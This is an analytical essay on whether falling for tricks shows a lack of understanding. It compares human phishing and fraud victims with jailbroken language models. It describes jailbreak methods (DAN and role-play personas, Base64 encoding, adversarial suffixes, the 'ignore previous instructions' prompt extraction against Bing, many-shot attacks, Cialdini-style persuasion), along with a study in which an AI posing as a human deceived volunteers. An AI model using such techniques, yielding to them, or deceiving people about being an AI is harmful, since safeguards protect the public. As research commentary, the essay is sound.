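It would be hard to argue that Troy Hunt doesn't understand phishing. He runs Have I Been Pwned, which tells people when their details turn up in stolen data, and he talks about scams on the radio every Monday when he is at home in Australia. In March 2025 he woke up jet-lagged in London to an email that seemed to come from Mailchimp, the company that sends out his newsletter. It led him to believe that he couldn't send the newsletter until he dealt with a problem on his account.

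He followed the link and typed in his password and a one-time code, and the page froze. Moments later he realised what had happened, logged in to the real site and changed his password, but the attackers' software had already copied about 16,000 records from his mailing list. The day before, he had spent a couple of hours at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre discussing how to promote a phishing-resistant way of logging in.

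Hunt, in *A Sneaky Phish Just Grabbed my Mailchimp Mailing List*, puts much of the blame on tiredness, since he had spotted countless similar emails before. He also thinks the email was urgent enough to worry him a little, but not so alarming that it might have made him suspicious. His phone did not display the sender's address, and Mailchimp normally made him log in on every visit, so another login request seemed routine.

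Hunt's one clear warning was that his password manager, which fills in a password only on a site it recognises, left the box empty. He carried on because this often happens on genuine sites, when a company has customers register at one web address and log in at another. Ignoring a warning that is usually a false alarm is another of the shortcuts Cialdini described, and it saves time except when the warning is real.

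Hunt wrote that he now felt what callers to his radio programme describe when they say "I feel so stupid". Willison (2025) took the incident as further evidence that phishing can catch "the most sophisticated among us". But neither stupidity nor sophistication is relevant here.

Hunt understood phishing and knew why passwords matter. The only thing he didn't know was that this page was fake. A critic could fairly say that he therefore misunderstood this request, but he worked out the truth on his own when the page froze, so he already had the knowledge he needed. The cause Hunt stressed most was jet lag, which has no obvious counterpart in a jailbreak.

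### Who falls for fraud

In 2006, researchers working with the investor education foundation of NASD, which then regulated American stockbrokers, compared known victims of investment fraud with non-victims. The victims scored higher on questions about financial literacy and were also more willing to listen to sales pitches from strangers. People who had lost money to fake lotteries had a different profile.

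A 2009 report by University of Exeter psychologists for Britain's Office of Fair Trading also found that victims often knew more than average about the subject of the scam, and that some put more thought into the offer than people who threw it away. Experience with real investments may make someone overconfident about judging a false one. Some people who replied understood the offer fairly well but made a poor bet. They half suspected a scam and gambled a small stake on a slim chance of an enormous prize.

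Other research suggests the opposite. A 2019 study by the Better Business Bureau's research institute, the FINRA Investor Education Foundation (formerly the NASD foundation) and Stanford's Center on Longevity surveyed people who had reported a scam to the Bureau. Those who had lost money tended to have lower financial literacy than those who had not, and were more likely to be lonely or short of money.

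The two American findings can both be right, because the researchers compared different groups. Everyone in the 2019 survey had encountered a scam, but many of the non-victims in the 2006 study may never have heard from a swindler. In an invented example, swindlers approach 30% of people who know about finance and 10% of everyone else, and they fool 10% of the knowledgeable people they approach and 20% of the others. Then 3% of all knowledgeable people become victims, compared with 2% of everyone else, even though knowledge halves the risk for anyone the swindlers approach.

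Swindlers choose their targets. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds in Southeast Asia, many of them victims of human trafficking. The scammers send friendly messages to strangers, spend weeks gaining their trust and then steer them towards fake investments, with small early winnings much like the convincer in Maurer's big con. They drop anyone who has little money, rarely replies or keeps expressing doubts. The people who lose money are therefore a selected group, and the fact that they were fooled is weak evidence of how easily the scam would fool a person picked at random.

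The French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than most of us suppose. He reasons from evolution that if listeners believed whatever they heard, speakers would exploit them until listening did more harm than good, and people would stop listening to one another. Since people still listen, they must be fairly good at filtering what they hear. Mercier thinks they compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the reasons for it and keep track of who is competent and who means them well. He adds that propaganda and advertising mostly fail to change minds, and that people more often go wrong by rejecting good information than by accepting bad.

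A theory like this has to explain why more than half of a university's staff would give a stranger their keys. One possible explanation is that nearly everyone who asks for a key in a university office has a proper reason, so habitual trust does little harm until a researcher or a thief exploits it. People may have evolved good defences against the lies of neighbours they meet every day, but not against those of a professional swindler they meet once. Mass email scams fit Mercier's theory better. Hardly anyone replies to them, and the computer scientist Cormac Herley suggested in 2012 that they are deliberately absurd, because this stops sceptics from replying and wasting the swindler's time.

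Mercier also argues that when people's more sophisticated thinking breaks down, they tend to fall back on rejecting messages they cannot evaluate properly, rather than becoming gullible. The Japanese finding that people with more severe cognitive decline may be safer from scams would fit this view, but the Chicago studies of scams and dementia are hard to reconcile with it.

### What training changes

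If victims are tricked because they don't know enough, teaching them should help. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested this on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California. Over eight months in 2023, the centre sent each employee a fake phishing email about once a month. Employees who clicked the link saw one of four short lessons, or an error page if they were in the randomly assigned control group.

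Training reduced the share of people who clicked by 1.7 percentage points on average. The centre also required everyone to take an annual security course, and employees who had just finished it clicked about as often as those who were overdue.

The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, compared with 30.8% for one about a change in vacation policy. The researchers assigned the emails at random, so the two groups should have known equally much about phishing on average. A click on the password email is therefore potentially much better evidence that someone lacks knowledge than a click on the vacation email. By the end of the study, 56% of the employees had clicked at least once.

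Among the employees, 56% clicked at least once and 3.5% clicked four times or more. If every employee had been equally likely to click on any given email, a rough calculation from the average rates suggests that those figures would have been about two-thirds and about 1%. Much of the clicking looks like bad luck, but a small group clicked more often than luck would explain, which supports Greenspan's view of gullibility as a pattern.

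The experiment is a weaker test of whether understanding protects people than it appears, because most employees learned very little. More than half of the training sessions lasted under ten seconds, and employees completed fewer than a quarter of them. People who finished interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click on a later email, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

Ho and colleagues also describe an experiment by Daniele Lain and colleagues in which training worked no better than emails that only warned employees of the consequences of failing again. If a reminder works as well as training, the employees probably lacked attention more than knowledge. The results at Twente suggest the same. The warning there cut compliance by about 25 percentage points, but CREST reports that the benefit disappeared when more time passed before the attack. The employees presumably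 still knew what a scam was but had stopped expecting one.

### A week of friendly messages

In early 2025 Gressel and colleagues tested whether an AI could do the patient, friendly part of a romance scam. They told volunteers the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked them to text two new acquaintances for a week. One was a person and the other a program built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The program split up its messages, added typing errors and waited before replying, and the researchers had told it to deny being an AI.

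On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 volunteers who finished, 46% (ten people) installed it for the AI and 18% (four) for the human. The volunteers also trusted the AI more, rating it 3.78 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.31 for the human (Greenberg, 2026, *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*).

The human partners in this comparison came from the university and had six hours of training, according to the original paper, though Greenberg's article calls the human partner an expert in romance scams. The paper also says that real scammers would probably have done better. The two partners asked for different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, and a volunteer might have wanted one more than the other. Volunteers also sent the AI at least 70% of their messages, so it had many more chances to win them over. One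 volunteer called the AI "a very good listener", and it may have succeeded by being tirelessly attentive, which takes no special skill at deception.

Some volunteers had doubts. One asked the AI whether it was using AI to write its answers, and believed it when it claimed to be typing between work projects. When the AI forgot a volunteer's name, it apologised for being forgetful, and the volunteer accepted the explanation. Greenberg reports that only one volunteer concluded without help that one of the partners was a chatbot.

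Yet when the researchers revealed that one of the two partners had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers. Gressel and colleagues attributed the result to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as obvious once it is known. That can explain why the answer felt obvious, but not why so many volunteers got it right. They must have noticed differences during the week and found innocent explanations for them. Choosing between two partners is also easier than suspecting one without being prompted. Most of the volunteers could tell the chatbot from the human when asked, but they had trusted it for a week because nobody had raised the question.

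## The first chatbot jailbreaks and what critics concluded from them, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and within days users were getting past its refusals for fun. The tricks they used are now outdated because developers have trained later models against them. But critics began to cite those tricks as evidence that chatbots do not understand what they are asked, and that argument is easier to judge if we look at the original cases.

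### Novelists, villains and DAN

*A new AI game* (Willison, 2022) describes a game in which the player asks ChatGPT outright for ideas for crimes, and it refuses. The player then has to persuade it, perhaps by saying the ideas are for evil characters in a novel, or by asking what a good person would do in a world where everything is reversed. Willison found that opening with the plain request made ChatGPT much harder to trick, but he still got it to suggest cannibalism.

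Most early tricks used fictional frames of this kind. Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* called role play the key to getting past the filters. The best-known persona was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a chatbot that supposedly had no rules. Other users told ChatGPT that it was acting in a play, according to Gizmodo. In a more sentimental story, it played a grandmother explaining how to make napalm. When a Tech Monitor journalist asked ChatGPT directly how to build a bomb, it refused, but it gave crude instructions when asked for them as part of a story about a villain with a captive hero.

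These personas never worked equally well on every model. In the spring of 2023, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt tried 30 methods on 32 harmful requests for their paper *Jailbroken* (2023). One popular role-play persona got OpenAI's GPT-4 to answer 75% of the requests and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 to answer none.

The old versions have since almost stopped working. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tried six fixed templates, including a DAN-style persona, on two recent Anthropic models. Each template was combined with 7,826 harmful requests, for 46,956 attempts per model. Opus 4.8 gave a harmful answer to 80 of them and Fable 5 to 17. Even if the persona accounted for all of those successes, it would have worked on about 1% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.2% of requests to Fable 5. Newly written persuasive prompts still work on such models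 more often than that.

### Why the tricks worked

Wei and colleagues had proposed both of the weaknesses NIST's guide later described: a model's trained goals compete, and its safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model can process. Researchers still rely on this account. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a prominent hypothesis but says the specific reasons for the failures are still not well understood.

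On this account, a model that answers a forbidden question inside a story may have understood the question and answered anyway, like the tax employees who knew they should not share a password but put helping a colleague first.

In one of the experiments, Wei and colleagues blamed a lack of understanding for a jailbreak's failure, whereas the critics had blamed it for jailbreaks' success. They wrote some requests in Base64, a standard encoding that makes text look like a jumble of letters and digits. GPT-4 answered 11 of the 32 encoded requests, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, answered only one. In most of the other cases GPT-3.5 Turbo gave no relevant answer, which they attributed to its "not having the capability to understand complex inputs". The con men David Maurer described likewise had trouble fooling dull marks.

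Suppose we know only that a trick worked on one of these two models, and that each was equally likely to be the target. If the trick was Base64 encoding, the odds are 11 to 1 that the model was GPT-4, though this figure depends on a single success against GPT-3.5 Turbo. If it was the role-play persona, which worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the odds are only about 1.3 to 1 that the model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker of the two. OpenAI had also given GPT-4 extensive safety training, so even that small difference may have nothing to do with understanding. Decoding a request is much easier than understanding why to refuse it, so GPT-4's failures show that it could read Base64, but not whether it knew what harm its answers could do.

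A model's resistance to a trick can be just as hard to interpret. Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request that came with a role-play persona, and Wei and colleagues saw evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play. But Claude also refused a harmless request that came with the same personas. It had apparently learned to avoid the personas whatever the user wanted, so its refusals don't show that it could tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

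Some jailbreaks are strings of characters that mean nothing to people, and no con works this way. Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?* describes how Matt Fredrikson and colleagues found such strings in 2023. A program repeatedly swapped pieces of text at the end of a harmful request and kept the changes that made the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The researchers developed the strings on models whose inner workings were public, then pasted them into ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude, where they also worked until the developers updated those chatbots. These strings support the critics' case better than DAN does, because no competent person would give up a secret on hearing gibberish. They are good evidence that models process text differently from people, though a different process might still amount to understanding.

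### Marcus on ChatGPT's guardrails

In *Inside the Heart of ChatGPT’s Darkness*, published about two months after ChatGPT's release, the cognitive psychologist Gary Marcus collected violent remarks, conspiracy theories and invented vaccine studies that people had got out of the chatbot, in one case with the DAN persona. He concluded that its guardrails relied on similarity between the words of a request and the words in the training data, which he considered "far more superficial, and more easily tricked" than "some kind of conceptual understanding that the system should not recommend violence".

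This is the clearest early statement of the inference from susceptibility. It is better than the bare version because Marcus offered a rival explanation, word matching, that would account for both the usual refusals and the ease of getting round them, rather than simply assuming that anyone who understood would have resisted. His explanation is plausible as a claim about the guardrails. Claude refused harmless role play, apparently because a guardrail responded to the form of the request and ignored its purpose. But the competing-goals account also explains why fiction worked, and it doesn't require the model to have lacked the concept of violence.

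Marcus went further and wrote that ChatGPT "has no idea of what it's talking about". The jailbreaks give this claim much less support. They impressed people because ChatGPT produced what the user had asked for, such as a fake vaccine study. Wei and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful only if the answer was on topic, so a model that lost track of the request would have appeared safer. Marcus noted that he had made the broader claim many times before, so he was probably not basing it on the jailbreaks.

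He also predicted that OpenAI would fix the faults he described and that users would soon find others, because the fixes were always superficial. New jailbreaks have kept appearing. But the staff of the Internal Revenue Service had a similar record in the auditors' three tests. We would expect repeated failure after correction whether the victim lacks the concept or has it and sometimes slips.

In his post about the crime game, Willison wrote just as bluntly that language models have "no genuine conception or understanding of what they're talking about". His reason was that models work by predicting the next word, not that the game had fooled one. He argued that nobody could therefore teach them never to list crimes. David C later reasoned similarly about prompt injection.

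The best-known argument that language models lack understanding predates ChatGPT and doesn't depend on jailbreaks. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues called the models "stochastic parrots", on the grounds that they choose words by probability and not to communicate meaning. Whether or not one accepts that argument, the fact that the DAN jailbreak worked on ChatGPT adds rather little to the case against understanding.

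Other critics said only that the refusals were shallow. Andrea Miotti of the AI safety startup Conjecture told Tech Monitor that safety training was "only operating at the outer layer" of a model. Sameer Singh, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, told Science News that such training changes how a model expresses things without removing what it has learned about bombs. Both criticisms could be true of a model that understands what a bomb does, just as a new employee may know what a password protects before hearing of a rule against sharing it.

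### Gullible models

Over the next two years Willison wrote less about understanding and more about gullibility. In *Stuff we figured out about AI in 2023*, Willison (2023) called gullibility "the biggest unsolved problem" and wrote that models "believe" what people tell them, with the quotation marks around the verb his own. He added that models have to do this to be useful. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract, for instance, wants the model to work from the contract as written. But an assistant that acts on people's behalf also has to doubt some of what it reads, and Willison pointed out that a human assistant who believed everybody would not be much help.

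In May 2024, Google's new search summaries were repeating jokes from Reddit and ideas from the satirical newspaper The Onion. In *Some goofy results from ‘AI Overviews’ in Google Search*, Willison called gullibility "a fundamental trait of all LLMs" (large language models). That December, *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024* (Willison, 2024) described how Google Search had drawn on a fan fiction site and presented an imaginary film, "Encanto 2", as real.

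None of these three posts concludes that a gullible model fails to understand. Willison's imaginary assistant can follow every instruction, and it gets into trouble because it follows instructions from anyone. The three-year-olds in Vikram Jaswal's experiments similarly put too much trust in what people say.

Willison did link gullibility to some missing ability. He suspected that nobody could fully cure it without building artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks. But even that may not be enough, since capable people are fooled too. Troy Hunt has made a career in computer security, and he still typed his password into a fake page.

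### Thacker's prediction

The comparison with human victims is almost as old as the jailbreaks. In February 2023 a Stanford student, Kevin Liu, got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions by telling it to ignore what it had been told before. Another student, Marvin von Hagen, got them by posing as a developer at OpenAI, a simple use of false authority. Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023) found the resemblance to social engineering uncanny. It asked whether this was a coincidence or a sign of something common to different kinds of intelligence. (The students were Bing's users, so "jailbreak" would be the better word for what they did.)

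Liu thought people were being unfair to Bing Chat. He told Ars Technica that a person has plenty of cues for judging whether a story makes sense, whereas the model has only the text it is given, so "even a good reasoning agent might be reasonably misled".

In October 2023 the security researcher Joseph Thacker developed the same idea in *Jailbreaking Humans vs Jailbreaking LLMs*. He asked readers to imagine sitting alone in a room, taking orders from aliens who will kill anyone who displeases them. One order is never to say anything offensive, and the next is to say something hateful. A person who knew nothing else about the aliens could only guess what they wanted, but someone who knew why they had built the system and why they cared about safety would realise that they wanted a refusal. The person in the room understands both orders but doesn't know enough about the aliens, and Thacker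 thought language models were in much the same position.

Thacker found it weird that models fall for these tricks when people recognize them immediately. But people who read a jailbreak usually already know that it is one, just as the Dutch academics surveyed about their office keys knew they were reading about a trick.

Thacker also predicted that jailbreaking would become much harder, and perhaps impossible, once models had very long context windows, which would let them take in far more text at once. Willison recorded that most models in 2023 accepted 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, and that by the end of 2024 every serious provider had one that accepted at least 100,000. Google's Gemini models accepted up to two million.

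Longer context windows helped attackers. In *Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Anil et al. (2024) filled prompts with hundreds of examples of the bad behaviour they wanted, too many to fit in older windows. The attack worked on the leading models of the time. Its effectiveness followed a power law, so each doubling of the number of examples changed it by about the same proportion.

Many-shot attacks can work even without harmful examples. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested open models on 50 harmful questions, chosen because models had refused them when asked plainly. Filling the prompt with harmless questions and answers, or with meaningless dummy text, often weakened refusals as much as harmful examples did. Length was not the only factor, since most of these prompts also gave the model a secret role to play, and the success rate fell at middling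 lengths before rising again near the maximum. Still, padding doesn't make a question harder to understand, so refusing a question in a short prompt and answering it in a long one doesn't show that the model was unable to understand it. The nearest human parallel may be Hunt's jet lag.

Thacker meant background knowledge of what the system is for and what its makers want, not dummy text. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) comes closer to testing that, because it measured how well a written safety instruction protected a model as the researchers added padding. The protection weakened as the prompt grew, until the model did worse with the instruction than without it. Defences that acted directly on the model's internal activity kept working at every length.

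Jailbreaking the leading models became harder in these years, as Thacker expected, but longer context windows don't seem to be the reason. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, credit stronger safeguards, which have pushed attackers towards more complicated methods. Thacker admitted at the end of his post that his prediction might be wrong, because people still get scammed every day even though their memories give them something close to unlimited context.

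## Human persuasion techniques tested on language models, since 2024

From 2024, researchers who had read the psychology of persuasion began to measure how often models answered requests with and without a persuasion technique, a comparison that a list of successful jailbreaks does not provide. Jordan (2026) reports in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* that Yi Zeng and colleagues got more forbidden requests answered by rewriting them using forty persuasion techniques. Robert Cialdini then joined researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School to test whether his seven principles of persuasion work on chatbots. The seventh, which he had added to his earlier list, is unity, the tendency to help people who share one's identity.

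### An insult and an anaesthetic

In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. For each persuasion principle, they wrote a persuasive prompt and a control prompt that matched it in length, tone and context. In the authority prompt, for example, the user says that a famous AI developer has promised the model's help, and in the control the promise comes from someone who knows nothing about AI. Without a matched control, we couldn't tell whether the famous name or the friendly chat around it made the difference.

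The researchers ran 1,000 conversations for every combination of request, principle and version, 28,000 in all, and used another model to judge whether each answer complied. GPT-4o mini complied in 33.3% of the control conversations and 72.0% of the persuasive ones. Commitment worked best, with the model complying with the real request every time after it had complied with a milder one. Without the milder request first, it gave the insult 19% of the time and the drug instructions less than 1% of the time.

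All seven drug controls asked for the same instructions, and none was meant to persuade, yet compliance ranged from 0.7% to 99.9%. Supposedly neutral wording could therefore affect compliance as much as the most effective persuasion. In the social proof control for the insult, the user said that only 8% of models had agreed to such a request, which should have discouraged compliance, but GPT-4o mini complied 90% of the time. The prompt also said that the request was for a study and that the user didn't mind, and either statement may explain most of that compliance.

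Insulting someone who has asked for it does little harm, so a model's compliance is weak evidence that it misunderstood anything. The effect also depended on the request. The average rise in compliance was 28 percentage points, rather than 39, in 70,000 conversations that used three other insults and two other drugs. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, persuasion raised compliance in only about half the cases, because in the rest the model already complied or refused almost every time.

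### Six chemicals and three reasoning models

The same group, with one more author, then ran a stricter test in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026). They used three reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Every request was for help making one of six regulated chemicals.

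The researchers took candidate chemicals from US government lists, grouped them by type and tried them all on the models. From each group, they then chose one that the models sometimes explained and sometimes refused to explain, which left room for persuasion to raise or lower compliance. Because of this selection, the control rate is not typical of requests about drugs, and the results are weak evidence about requests that models always refuse.

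The researchers ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, chemical, principle and version, 126,000 in total. Newer models often answer only partially, so the researchers replaced the yes-or-no judgment with three levels. Refusals counted as no compliance, answers that named the ingredients but left out key details such as quantities or temperatures as partial compliance, and answers that gave a substantive method with specific figures as full compliance.

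Another model scored the conversations. Two people checked its scoring on a random sample of 70, and the scores correlated at about 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The scoring model may have made mistakes, but these could create a false effect only if they were more common in one version than in the other.

Compliance rose from 35.3% in the control conversations to 51.3% in the persuasive ones. Both figures include partial answers, since Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, describes them as compliance "in some capacity". Jordan likewise treats the study's results for GPT-5 mini as the share of requests it did not refuse. So 51.3% is not the share of conversations that produced a usable recipe. In a partial answer, the model withheld the details someone would need to make the chemical. It may have learned to do so without knowing why those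 details matter, but a partial answer is not clear evidence that the model failed to understand the rule's purpose.

The table gives the results for each principle. The 2025 figures are averages over the two requests, and the last column uses the 2026 figures.

| Principle | What the persuasive version changed in 2026 | Compliance in 2025 | Compliance in 2026 | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
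| Authority | A famous scientist asks instead of a stranger | 18% to 84% | 25% to 35% | 1.6 |
| Commitment | The model has already answered an easier, related request | 10% to 100% | 47% to 83% | 5.5 |
| Liking | The user praises the model's explanations | 64% to 75% | 19% to 26% | 1.5 |
| Reciprocity | The user claims to have taken more trouble over a favour | 49% to 57% | 24% to 31% | 1.4 |
| Scarcity | Technical data imply that time is running out | 31% to 81% | 54% to 63% | 1.5 |
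| Social proof | The user adds that other students often ask | 46% to 57% | 57% to 76% | 2.4 |
| Unity | A sister asks instead of a stranger | 16% to 50% | 23% to 45% | 2.7 |

Each of the seven principles raised compliance on all three models, though two of the 21 increases were not statistically significant. Commitment alone accounts for about a third of the average rise. Meincke and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the principles, because the effects depended heavily on how they wrote the prompts. The control rates support this warning, since they ranged from 19% to 57% for the same six chemicals, a spread more than twice the average effect of persuasion.

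The number of conversations can also make the study seem broader than it was. The researchers wrote one pair of prompts for each principle and sent it repeatedly. We therefore know quite precisely how three models respond to seven pairs of prompts, but not how they would respond to other appeals to authority or friendship.

Persuasion raised compliance much less in the second study than in the 2025 study, but we can't tell whether reasoning made the models harder to persuade, because every model in the second study had reasoning switched on, and the models, requests, prompts and scoring all differed between the two.

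### Are models easier to persuade than people?

Odds ratios allow a rough comparison with experiments on people, because they adjust for different starting points. The odds of compliance are the share of trials that ended in compliance divided by the share that did not. Compliance of 35.3% gives odds of 0.55 and compliance of 51.3% gives odds of 1.05, so persuasion multiplied the odds by about 1.9. (Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* says that the odds more than doubled, possibly because the researchers adjusted for differences between models and chemicals.)

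The commitment technique raised the models' odds of complying from 0.89 to 4.88, an odds ratio of 5.5. In Freedman and Fraser's soap survey of women in Palo Alto, a small first request raised agreement from 22.2% to 52.8%, an odds ratio of 3.9. On these figures, the foot-in-the-door technique worked better on the models than on the women surveyed.

However, the human figure varies between studies. Freedman and Fraser's second experiment, with the ugly road safety sign, gives a ratio of about 16, while the pooled result of later experiments is equivalent to about 2. The models' ratio of 5.5 is well inside that range.

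The requests were also very different. Letting strangers search their homes was a lawful favour but a real imposition on the women, whereas the models were asked for something their developers wanted them to refuse, and they lost nothing by complying. The researchers chose chemicals for which the models neither always accepted nor always refused the request, but the household visit wasn't chosen that way. The percentages also measure slightly different things. Each woman decided once, so 52.8% is the share of women who agreed, while 83% is how often three models complied when asked thousands of times.

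In the door-in-the-face technique, someone asks for too much, gets a refusal and then asks for less. Cialdini and colleagues found in 1975 that it raised people's compliance with the smaller request from 16.7% to 50.0%. Jordan found that it raised compliance by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 29.3% to 65.8%. Which effect is larger depends on the measure. The model's compliance rose more in percentage points (36.5 against 33.3), but the odds ratio was higher for people (5.0 against 4.6).

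A language model can also come close to the human ratio while behaving very differently from people. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) describes a rerun of the soap survey in which a language model played the householders. The first request raised agreement to the visit from 2.8% to 8.3%, a ratio of about 3, close to the human 3.9, but even then the simulated householders refused more than 90% of the time.

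### Sisters, scientists and precedents

In the published examples for authority and unity, both versions cast the model as a chemistry student in a short scene. A stranger asks the question in the control, while a famous scientist who died decades ago or the student's sister asks it in the persuasive version. Since both versions contain the scene, it can't by itself explain the difference in their results. But the scientist or the sister might make no difference outside a story. Meincke and colleagues would have needed to try the same appeals without the scene to find out.

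The scene also changes what the experiment tests. The caller in Charles Hofling's experiment wanted the nurses to believe he was a doctor. Nobody in the Wharton experiment claims to be a long-dead scientist, so the model has no false claim to believe. A model continuing the story might naturally have a student say more to a sister than to a stranger. Knowledge at Wharton reports that this one change raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66% for one of the chemicals, a steroid. The model may have understood the family relationship well but given too little weight to the fact that a real user would read the answer.

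The commitment result may have a different cause in language models than in people. Freedman and Fraser thought that people who agree to a small request come to see themselves as helpful. For a language model, an earlier answer might simply act as a precedent. If the conversation already contains one answer about making a chemical, another is a likely continuation. Many-shot jailbreaks exploit the same tendency.

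Jordan calls the Wharton treatment "scripted prior compliance", which suggests that the researchers supplied the earlier answer instead of having the model write a new one each time. If so, the model had not agreed to anything in that conversation. The human equivalent would be showing someone a record of a favour they never did and then asking for a bigger one.

The commitment control had no earlier exchange, so the effect might have come simply from having a prior conversation. Jordan's results count against this. Across nine models, first answering a harmless question on the same topic lowered compliance with the next request by an average of 17.8 percentage points. The content of the earlier answer therefore probably mattered, although Jordan requested opinions about institutions rather than chemical methods.

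A model that refuses at first may also be more likely to keep refusing. Jordan cites tests in several languages in which attacks succeeded 6.6% of the time when the model's first response was a refusal, compared with 54.7% otherwise. The requests refused at first may just have been more obviously harmful, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from an experiment.

Researchers could try to separate the two explanations by attributing the earlier answer to a different assistant. If that answer still made the model more likely to comply, this would suggest that the model was following a precedent, since a wish to be consistent with itself should have little effect in that case. Under either explanation, the model could have understood the second request.

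Jordan also cites jailbreaks that start with innocent requests and build up to harmful ones, which succeed between 84% and 94% of the time on average. None of the human experiments had a success rate close to that.

### "Parahuman"

The models in the Wharton study sometimes recognised in their reasoning what the user was doing. One responded to praise by writing that the user was "trying to butter me up". Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance falls sharply when a model detects a tactic, which they compare to people rebelling against an obvious sales pitch. The researchers therefore had to be subtler, for example by hiding the deadline in a long list of dull technical details.

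The average rise of 16 percentage points therefore comes from prompts that the researchers adjusted partly to avoid notice. Cruder attempts might have achieved less, or backfired. This makes the study a better guide to what a careful manipulator can do than to how the models respond to ordinary flattery.

A model that identifies flattery and then refuses seems to have understood something about the user's purpose. A critic could answer that human writing often describes people responding to flattery with suspicion, and that the model is repeating this pattern. That may be right, but it doesn't infer a lack of understanding from the model being fooled, since here the model resisted.

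Meincke and colleagues call the models "parahuman", meaning that they act as if they had human motives. They suggest that models learn from human text how people usually respond to experts, favours and family, and that further training rewards answers people find polite and cooperative. This fits rather well with their observation that models were more likely to comply when told that people in a survey said they should, while citing a survey of AIs had no effect.

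The same researchers say that models respond this way "despite lacking subjective experience or understanding". They did not test for understanding, so this is an assumption. It also undermines the argument that being fooled shows a lack of understanding. If people who understand and models that don't both give in to the same appeals, then giving in is not evidence of whether a model understands.

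Learning from human text explains why models might be open to persuasion, but not why the 2025 controls varied so widely. It also doesn't obviously explain why the same technique would push different models in opposite directions.

### The same technique, opposite results

In August 2026, Jordan tested the door-in-the-face technique, which follows a refused large request with a smaller one, on nine models. The smaller requests were for an opinion, such as which airline has the worst safety culture. The larger request in that case was to rank every airline, declare the ranking objectively correct and call anyone who disagreed a fool. Opus 5 was much more likely to grant the smaller request after refusing the larger one than when a user asked for it directly. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was less likely to, granting 24.7% of the smaller requests when asked directly and 1.7% after refusing the larger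 ones.

Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance fell from 29.8% to 13.8%, although each of Cialdini's seven principles had made it more compliant in the Wharton study. The newest OpenAI model in the test also became less compliant, while the four other Anthropic models became more compliant.

The smaller request was worded identically whether or not a larger one came before it. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro granted it about equally often when asked directly, so there is no sign that either understood it better. They differed in how they reacted after refusing the larger request. People who notice the door-in-the-face technique tend to resist it, but none of the models' 5,400 replies mentioned a persuasion tactic, so noticing it probably doesn't explain why the smaller request was sometimes granted less often after a refusal.

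In another part of the study, Jordan took 265 requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, that models had refused at least some of the time. Jordan rewrote each as a request to explain the same topic, and the models answered 263 of the rewritten versions every time. Gary Marcus had argued in 2023 that ChatGPT's guardrails worked by matching words. If these later models refused mainly because of words connected with a topic, they should have refused more of the requests for explanations. But the rewriting also changed other words, and Jordan did not try it on the most harmful requests, so this is only moderate evidence that the refusals depended on what the user would get.

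Models also differ in which kinds of appeal work best. In *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, Alizadeh Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and colleagues (2025) found that authority was the most effective of the seven principles on two open models and the least effective on another. Their overall success rates are harder to interpret because they compared one plain request with seven persuasive versions and counted a success if any of the seven worked. Vicuna answered 19% of requests in their plain form and 72% when it was given all seven persuasive versions. Seven independent tries at 19% each would produce at least one success about 78% of the time without any persuasion. Repeated tries are rarely independent, so persuasion may still have helped, but the comparison can't show by how much.

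In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested whether extra reasoning protects a model from all such influences. They adapted an online shopping experiment originally run on people. Six models made 3,600 trips to a simulated grocery shop, with reasoning either off or set high. Some trips included a preselected product, and others included a cue based on social influence.

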